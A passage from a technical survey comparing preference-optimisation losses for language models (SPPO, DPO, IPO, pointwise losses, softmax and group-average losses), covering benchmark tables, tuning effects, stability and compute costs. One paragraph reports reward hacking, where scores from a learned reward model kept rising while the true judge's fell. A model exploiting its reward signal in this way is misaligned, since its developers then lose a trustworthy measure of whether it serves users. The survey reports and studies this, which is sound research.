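To justify this constant, Wu and colleagues assume that for any two completions, one always beats the other, and that each is equally likely to be the better one. With many completions, each wins about half of its comparisons, so every reward is one half and Z is exp(η/2). But a model could learn nothing from these rewards, because no completion would be better than any other.

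One half is better justified as the average reward, because a model playing against itself wins half the time on average, whatever the judge prefers. Like the Kimi loss, SPPO therefore subtracts the average reward, which is always at most V(x).

The gap is widest when the judge ranks all completions consistently and the better one always wins. P(y ≻ π_t) is then the share of completions that y beats, which is QRPO's quantile. The rewards are uniformly distributed, so the exact constant is again β log(β(exp(1/β) − 1)).

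| β | η | Exact V | V − ½ | Error in the target log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.504 | 0.004 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.541 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.770 | 0.270 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.954 | 0.454 | 45 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.493 | 493 |

One half is a good approximation when η is small. It suits the convergence theorem for SPPO well, because η there shrinks as the number of rounds grows, but the experiments used η = 1,000.

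Wu and colleagues also defend the constant as a baseline that only reduces noise, as in GRPO. This argument holds as long as the completions are sampled at random from the model being trained. In their experiments, however, they sampled five completions at the start of each round and trained on only the best and the worst.

With a consistent judge, the best of five responses has an estimated win probability of 0.9, counting its comparison with itself as half a win, and the worst has 0.1. At η = 1,000, SPPO gives them target log-ratios of +400 and −400. The exact constant would give −93 and −893, so training would lower the probability of both. A short training run can't reach either set of targets, but their signs determine the direction of the first updates. SPPO raises the winner's probability because its constant is too low. An exact constant at the same β would cause the displacement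 that Wu and colleagues want to avoid.

A little algebra shows what the constant does in a pairwise setting. With a hard label and implicit rewards a for the winner and b for the loser, the loss is

(a − ½)² + (b + ½)² = ½(a − b − 1)² + ½(a + b)²

The first term on the right is half the IPO loss, where IPO is a method related to DPO that aims for a fixed gap. The second term penalises any change in the sum of the two log-ratios, like one of Asadi and colleagues' penalties. So for a single pair, SPPO amounts to IPO with a penalty on displacement.

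### SPPO's results

Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for three rounds on UltraFeedback prompts. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, judged the completions. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The model scored 17.1% before this training.

| Round | DPO | IPO | SPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 24.8 |
| 2 | 24.2 | 21.1 | 26.9 |
| 3 | 22.3 | 20.1 | 28.5 |

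The methods perform about equally at first, but SPPO moves ahead because it keeps improving. The comparison with IPO is the most relevant to the constant, because for a pair of responses the two losses differ mainly in the restraint. SPPO also did best on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. After three rounds, accuracy was 42.7% with SPPO, 37.5% with IPO and 32.3% with DPO, compared with 41.9% before training.

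However, the DPO baseline may have been weak. A public model from Snorkel, trained from the same starting point with three rounds of DPO and the same judge, reached 26.4% on AlpacaEval 2, 2.1 points below SPPO. SPPO also leads on Arena-Hard (23.3% to 20.7%), but the two are nearly level on MT-bench (7.59 and 7.58). Wu and colleagues describe how to estimate log Z from further samples, but they used the fixed value of one half in their experiments. Their results show that this value works, but not whether a more accurate constant would do better or worse.

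*S-SPPO* (2026) objects to a different part of the target, the margin P(y ≻ π_t) − ½, which it describes as uncalibrated. It adjusts the margin according to how similar the winning and losing completions are in meaning. Razin and colleagues found a link between similar pairs and displacement, which gives this idea some support, although their measure compares hidden vectors rather than meaning itself.

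## Comparisons across objectives under matched conditions

Most of the results so far come from researchers who were introducing a method and chose the competing methods, data and settings themselves. Two larger studies train models with many objectives in the same way. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight losses that use only preference labels. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, compared a smaller set that includes losses with explicit scores. Sun and colleagues are not entirely neutral, because they work at NVIDIA, which has used one of these losses in its own models.

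### Eight losses, one protocol

Gorbatovski and colleagues first trained base models to imitate answers from UltraChat, a dataset of conversations. They then trained copies of each model on the preference pairs in UltraFeedback, one copy for each loss and setting. For every loss they tried at least six values of β, usually with three or four learning rates.

DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise losses. ORPO replaces DPO's log-ratio with the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the length-normalised probability of a completion. The other four losses are pointwise. ASFT uses the same log-odds as ORPO, but has separate terms for raising the log-odds of the preferred completion and lowering those of the rejected one. APO-Zero and NCA are similar but use log-ratios. Cal-DPO extends DPO's loss with fixed targets for both log-ratios.

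The table gives length-controlled win rates (LC) on AlpacaEval 2 for two Llama models and the Arena-Hard score of the larger one. It also gives the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B on six sets of mathematics problems after training on mathematical preference pairs.

| Loss | Type | 3B, LC | 8B, LC | 8B, mean LC of best three settings | 8B, Arena-Hard | 14B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
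| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 26.2 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 27.0 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 25.7 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 20.3 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

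With the 8-billion-parameter model, every pairwise loss outperformed every pointwise loss, by 5.1 points on average. The same pattern appeared with Mistral-7B, but the gap was small or absent with the 3-billion-parameter model. On the easier task of summarising Reddit posts, models trained with seven of the eight losses won between 90% and 93% of comparisons.

The order within the pairwise group means little. ORPO has the best single result on the 8B model, but the average of its three best settings is the lowest of the four. Gorbatovski and colleagues also seem to have picked the best setting by its score on AlpacaEval 2 itself, which inflates the scores of losses tried with many settings. This can't explain the pairwise lead, because on the 8B model NCA was tried with 36 combinations of settings, DPO with 18 and SimPO with 7.

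Length normalisation can't explain the pairwise lead either, because both groups include methods that divide by length (SimPO, ORPO and ASFT) and methods that don't (the other five). Length does account for some of the raw lead, which at 7.4 points is larger than the length-controlled lead.

To test significance, Gorbatovski and colleagues compared all 70 ways of splitting eight methods into two groups of four. On the 8B model, the true split gave the largest difference on each of four measures, so each p-value was 1/70, or about 0.014. This test treats each method as one observation and doesn't account for variation between repeated training runs, which they don't appear to have measured.

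The cleanest evidence comes from comparing losses that differ only in how they use the score. ORPO and ASFT use the same score, and ORPO leads by 7.4 points on the 8B model. Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated this test in mathematics with two other scores from recent papers. The pairwise version led by 0.2 and 0.3 points on a 7B model, and by 2.4 and 0.9 points on the 14B model.

Cal-DPO scored below IPO in every column, which weakly suggests that penalising changes in a pair's total probability can reduce chat quality. Cal-DPO's added terms pull the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses towards 1/(2β) and −1/(2β) respectively. Like SPPO's loss on a single pair, this amounts to a fixed target for the gap between the log-ratios, as in IPO, plus a penalty on any change in their sum. The evidence is weak because this penalty has full weight in Cal-DPO, much more than in N-DPO, and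 because Cal-DPO and IPO differ in other ways.

The mathematics results also contradict an earlier one. In the paper that introduced NCA, it beat DPO by ten points on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraInteract. Gorbatovski and colleagues used the mathematical part of the same dataset, and DPO beat NCA by 30.2% to 28.6% on Qwen2.5-7B and by 32.8% to 30.8% on the 14B model. The fixed β of 0.1 in the NCA paper probably doesn't explain the discrepancy, because 0.1 was also DPO's best value on the 7B model in the new study. The starting model or the learning rate may explain it.

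### The average score of a prompt

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the split to what they call prompt bias, the average score that the model gives to a prompt's completions. In this report's terms, prompt bias is the common level of the log-ratios, which likelihood displacement lowers.

Suppose that β = 1 and that a model scores the preferred completion 3 and the rejected one 1, so it already ranks them correctly. DPO pushes the preferred completion up and the rejected one down with equal weights of σ(−2) = 0.119, so the pushes sum to zero. ASFT pushes the preferred completion up with a weight of 1 − σ(3) = 0.047 and the rejected one down with a weight of σ(1) = 0.731. The net push of −0.684 mostly lowers the overall level of the pair's scores, even though their ranking needed no correction. Gorbatovski and colleagues prove that the pushes of any pairwise loss sum to zero for each prompt,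 while those of a pointwise loss generally do not. They hypothesise that pointwise training uses some of the network's capacity to adjust levels, leaving less for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with 2,000 prompts, each a single number with two numerical answers. In the biased version, they added 0.9 to both answers for half of the prompts. Without the bias, all losses ranked the answers equally well. With the bias, pairwise losses did better than the others when the network had three hidden units, but not when it had only one unit or more than four. The researchers interpreted this as matching their language model results, where a gap appeared only at intermediate difficulty.

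The toy problem favours pairwise losses by design, because a score that copied the answer's value would rank every pair correctly, whereas a pointwise loss also requires the network to learn where the bias applies. The evidence from real models is weaker. For the 8B model, more of the variation in scores lay between prompts after pairwise training than after pointwise training, as the hypothesis predicts, but results for the 3B model were mixed. Nobody measured difficulty independently, so almost any pattern of gaps could fit the explanation.

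The study also doesn't test normalisation for each prompt directly, because none of its pointwise losses uses a prompt constant computed from rewards. With hard labels, NCA's target for the preferred completion is log 2 for every prompt. InfoNCA and the variance loss belong with the pairwise losses, because their pushes sum to zero. Direct Reward Optimization, QRPO and the penalty in N-DPO all act on the level. If the hypothesis is right, even a perfect constant would use some capacity, but it would move each prompt towards the correct level.

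### Scores, candidate sets and new completions

Sun and colleagues ran an experiment in which they knew the preferences exactly, because a large reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, replaced the human labellers. They used it to score the starting model's completions for 120,000 prompts, and later to evaluate the trained models. The evaluation therefore measures how well a loss optimises for a given judge, without the noise that made MT-bench scores too unstable to be useful here. It does not correct for response length.

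Two of their losses are already known under other names. One compares softmax shares over the candidates, as InfoNCA does. The other subtracts the average of the other completions' residuals from each residual, which gives GVPO's variance loss up to a scale factor. The table shows win rates over the starting model, with 95% intervals from three training runs for the 8B model and a single run for the 70B model.

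| Loss | Completions per prompt | Source | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2 | Fixed | 70.5 ± 1.2 | 81.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | Fixed | 71.6 ± 1.1 | 79.6 |
| KTO | 2 | Fixed | 65.8 ± 3.0 | 68.9 |
| Candidate softmax | 2 | Fixed | 69.1 ± 1.5 | 78.7 |
| Candidate softmax | 4 | Fixed | 70.2 ± 1.5 | 77.1 |
| Group average | 2 | Fixed | 63.3 ± 1.3 | 72.1 |
| Group average | 4 | Fixed | 60.1 ± 0.3 | 76.1 |
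| Candidate softmax | 4 | Current model | 78.6 ± 0.1 | 85.7 |
| Group average | 4 | Current model | 77.9 ± 0.5 | 78.5 |

On fixed data, the softmax with exact scores does no better than DPO, which uses no information except which completion won. The group average does worse than both. These results conflict with those for REBEL and GVPO, whose squared losses beat DPO in their own papers.

The ranges searched for β and η may be part of the reason. In both losses, η multiplies the rewards, and the ideal solution depends only on β/η. For the softmax, Sun and colleagues tried β from 0.001 to 0.01 and η from 1 to 100, so β/η could be as low as 0.00001. For the group average on fixed data, they kept η at 1 and tried β from 0.003 to 0.1, so the ratio never went below 0.003. The softmax runs could therefore use settings whose ideal solution changes the model much more.

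Using four completions instead of two also made no clear difference. But Sun and colleagues sampled several completions and paired the highest-scoring one with another chosen at random. Training on two completions therefore already benefited from scoring more than two, so the comparison probably understates the value of a larger set.

### What has to be equal

On the 8B model, whether the group average beats DPO depends on the source of the completions. When trained on four fixed completions per prompt, the group average loses to DPO by 10.4 points. When trained on four new completions per prompt, it beats DPO trained on fixed pairs by 7.4 points (77.9% to 70.5%). Authors often make only the second comparison, and might then wrongly credit the gain to subtracting the average.

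The next table shows how much results for 8B models changed when the conditions changed but the loss did not. The first four rows use win rates from Sun and colleagues, and the last two use length-controlled rates from Gorbatovski and colleagues.

| Loss | Change in conditions | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate softmax | Four completions instead of two | +1.1 |
| Candidate softmax | New completions instead of fixed ones | +8.4 |
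| Candidate softmax, new completions | Learned reward model instead of the true judge | −21.3 |
| DPO | Three rounds with new data instead of one | +15.0 |
| ASFT | β tuned instead of fixed at 1 | +8.3 |
| ORPO | Imitation training first, not in the same loss | +9.3 |

Each of these effects, except that of the number of completions, is larger than the 5.1-point gap between pairwise and pointwise losses. A gain can therefore be attributed to normalisation only if both methods use the same number of completions from the same source and the same reward information.

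The online runs that used the true judge could query it about any new text. When Sun and colleagues trained a reward model on the preference pairs and used it in place of the judge, the softmax's win rate fell to 57.3%, well below that of DPO trained on the same pairs. The learned model's scores kept rising while the true judge's fell, a pattern known as reward hacking. A method that needs scores for new completions may therefore beat DPO when a good reward model exists and lose to it when only preference labels are available.

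Tuning objectives equally well can require different settings, because β has a different effect in each loss. On the 8B model, the best β was 0.003 for DPO and 0.0003 for NCA. Mahadik, Golebiowski and Salinas (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, found that DPO's best learning rate changes with model size and that good settings do not carry over between datasets. Validation loss also predicted benchmark results poorly. Using published settings for each competing method is therefore risky. In *GAW-PO* (2026), a model trained with SimPO did not learn at all at the learning rate from SimPO's official code, and the researchers had to double it.

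The stopping point is also part of tuning. *TGDPO* (2025), which introduced a variant of DPO, reports a test in which one of ordinary DPO's scores fell from 41.7 to 30.7 when training continued until the loss converged. A loss with finite targets might therefore score higher than DPO after long training, but not when both stop at their best checkpoint.

Length and the judge also have to match. The split that Gorbatovski and colleagues found on the 8B model also appeared on MT-Bench with Kimi K2.5 as judge, so it does not depend on a single judge.

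Even if all these conditions match, comparing two losses does not isolate the effect of the normalising constant. To isolate it, researchers would have to keep the same loss and change only the constant, as Liu and colleagues did when they replaced FlowRL's learned constant with random numbers.

### Comparisons published since

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares eight algorithms and 20 variants of DPO in about 240 training runs on Qwen2.5 models of up to seven billion parameters. Each DPO variant was trained with five seeds, and the choice among them changed results by about one point. The training paradigm changed results by about ten points and model size by about 50. The ranking of the algorithms also changed with model size, the task, and how strictly the researchers matched answers. The study used synthetic preferences and a single family of models, so the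 one-point figure may not hold for chat, where Gorbatovski and colleagues found larger gaps.

DPO was also hard to beat in narrower tests. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) trained the same 8B model on the same pairs with DPO and SimPO. DPO averaged 63.4 across 11 benchmarks and SimPO 62.4, with a wider gap on AlpacaEval 2, at 36.1 to 28.4. In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026), variants including IPO, KTO and ORPO did not consistently improve on DPO at writing product reviews, scored by word overlap with real ones. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) kept DPO fixed and varied the dataset. A smaller mixture, selected by reward and quality, did better than larger individual datasets.

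### Five meanings of stability

Authors often call a method stable without saying what they measured. "Stable" can mean at least five things, and a loss may do well on one and badly on another.

| Meaning | Measurement | Independent comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Little drift | KL divergence from the reference model | Gorbatovski and colleagues, eight losses; Sun and colleagues, two losses |
| Preferred completions keep their likelihood | Change in their log-probability | Neither study reports it |
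| Steady updates | Norm of the gradient, especially sudden peaks | Neither study reports it |
| Tolerance of different settings | Spread of results across β and learning rates | Gorbatovski and colleagues, eight losses |
| Repeatable training | Spread of results across random seeds | Sun and colleagues, three runs per loss on the 8B model; *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, five seeds for DPO variants |

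Gorbatovski and colleagues examined drift by plotting quality against KL divergence for the 8B model. Pairwise losses reached higher win rates, but the confidence intervals of the two groups of losses overlapped. Sun and colleagues compared the softmax with the group average on new completions. Rewards rose faster and KL divergence grew more slowly with the softmax.

Several of their group-average runs also crashed partway through, while none of the softmax runs did. A likely reason is that the softmax limits each push, because the difference between two shares always lies between −1 and 1. The group average pushes in proportion to a residual's distance from the mean, which has no limit. This would fit Liu and colleagues' finding that clipping the errors makes such a loss much more stable.

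Sensitivity to settings varied more within the pairwise group than between the groups. Scores from the three best settings on the 8B model had a standard deviation of 2.3 points for ORPO and at most 1.0 for every other loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues also found that log-ratio losses, which keep the reference model in the formula, were generally less likely to lose quality as the ratio of learning rate to β changed.

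Repeated runs with the same settings can differ enough to change a ranking. KTO had the widest interval in the experiments of Sun and colleagues, at ±3.0 points. *CaveBench* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning, reports two training runs for each of two methods. Both SimPO runs scored 57.2%, while the KTO runs scored 47.8% and 50.3% and differed by 6.5 points on the questions with four events. Two runs are too few to show that KTO is less repeatable in general, but a single run would be a poor basis for claiming a two-point lead.

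The two gaps in the table matter most for normalisation, because researchers usually argue for controlling a prompt's reward level on the grounds that it prevents likelihood displacement. Most measurements comparing such losses on gradient norms and the likelihood of preferred responses come from researchers testing their own methods.

### Costs per prompt

The objectives also differ in how much text and how many scores they need. The table lists what each method's main experiments used. If new completions need scores, training also requires a reward model or a program that checks answers.

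| Method | New completions per prompt | Rewards per prompt | Extra network to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, SimPO, N-DPO | None | None | None |
| InfoNCA, NCA | None | Four stored scores in UltraFeedback | None |
| Reward Partitioning Optimization | None | Several stored scores | None |
| Direct Reward Optimization | None | One stored score | Value network |
| QRPO | One or more from the reference model, once | One for each of these and for each training completion | None |
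| SPPO | Five per round | Comparisons among the five | None |
| REBEL (chat) | Five per round | Five per round | None |
| A*-PO | Eight once, then one per use of the prompt | The same number | None |
| GVPO (mathematics) | Five per use | Five per use | None |
| FlowRL | Eight per use | Eight per use | Small network for log Z |
| GFlowRL | 16 per use | 16 per use | None |
| BRAIn | 32 | 32 | None |

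All of these except SimPO also need log-probabilities from the reference model.

Generating text is usually the slow part of training, especially for methods that need new text from the current model at every step. Sun and colleagues recommend a compromise in which the model generates a whole dataset, finishes training on it, and then repeats the process a few times. Their 70B model won 90.3% of comparisons after three rounds of this, and 90.1% with continuous generation.

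Online training can use more completions per prompt than a fixed set of pairs but fewer in total. On the 70B model, the online runs stopped after at most 250 updates of 64 prompts each, which covers 13% of the 120,000 prompts. At four completions per prompt, that is at most 64,000 completions, compared with 240,000 for a fixed set with one pair per prompt. The online runs still produced the best single-round model.

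Tuning can take more compute than any of this. One run in the main study by Gorbatovski and colleagues took three to six hours on eight A100 processors, or one to two GPU-days. The 36 combinations for NCA on one model therefore required roughly 36 to 72 GPU-days, and the whole study used about 651. If a more complicated loss adds a setting with three plausible values, a full search takes three times as long.

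### What open models use

Developers of open models have mostly stayed with losses in which the constant cancels. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the recipe for Olmo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, as DPO with each log-ratio divided by the length of its completion. Its run with Olmo 2 7B and an independent reproduction with the 1B model in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) both set β to 5. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) uses the same loss and β, and credits the loss to Lambert and colleagues. A β of 5 looks much larger than the usual values, but for a completion of 500 tokens it corresponds to 0.01 in ordinary DPO. Removing the penalty from N-DPO gives the same loss.

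NVIDIA used scores to train Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct. According to Sun and colleagues, the training included the softmax loss with two fixed completions per prompt, which amounts to DPO with soft labels. For a later model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, NVIDIA switched to a reinforcement learning method that subtracts from each completion's reward the average reward of the other completions in its group. This subtraction mainly reduces noise, as it does with GRPO in DeepSeek-R1. The loss for Kimi K2, in contrast, uses the average reward in place of V(x).

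The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) calls the preference stage of the Think model "Preference Tuning with Delta Learning". *GAW-PO* describes the corresponding stage of the 7B Instruct model as DPO with one pass over the data and 128 pairs per batch, which agrees with Lambert's account. Delta learning is a way of choosing the pairs. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, the preferred completions came from a Qwen model with three billion parameters and the rejected ones from a version half that size. Both were weak compared with the 8B model being trained, but DPO still improved that model's average score by about six points.

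A pairwise loss is particularly well suited to preference pairs in which both completions are worse than what the model usually writes. The ideal model should make both less probable, and DPO allows this. NCA with hard labels would still aim to raise the probability of the preferred completion. A pointwise loss with an accurate prompt constant would in principle lower both probabilities, but it would need scores and samples from the reference model to determine whether each should rise or fall, which DPO leaves open.
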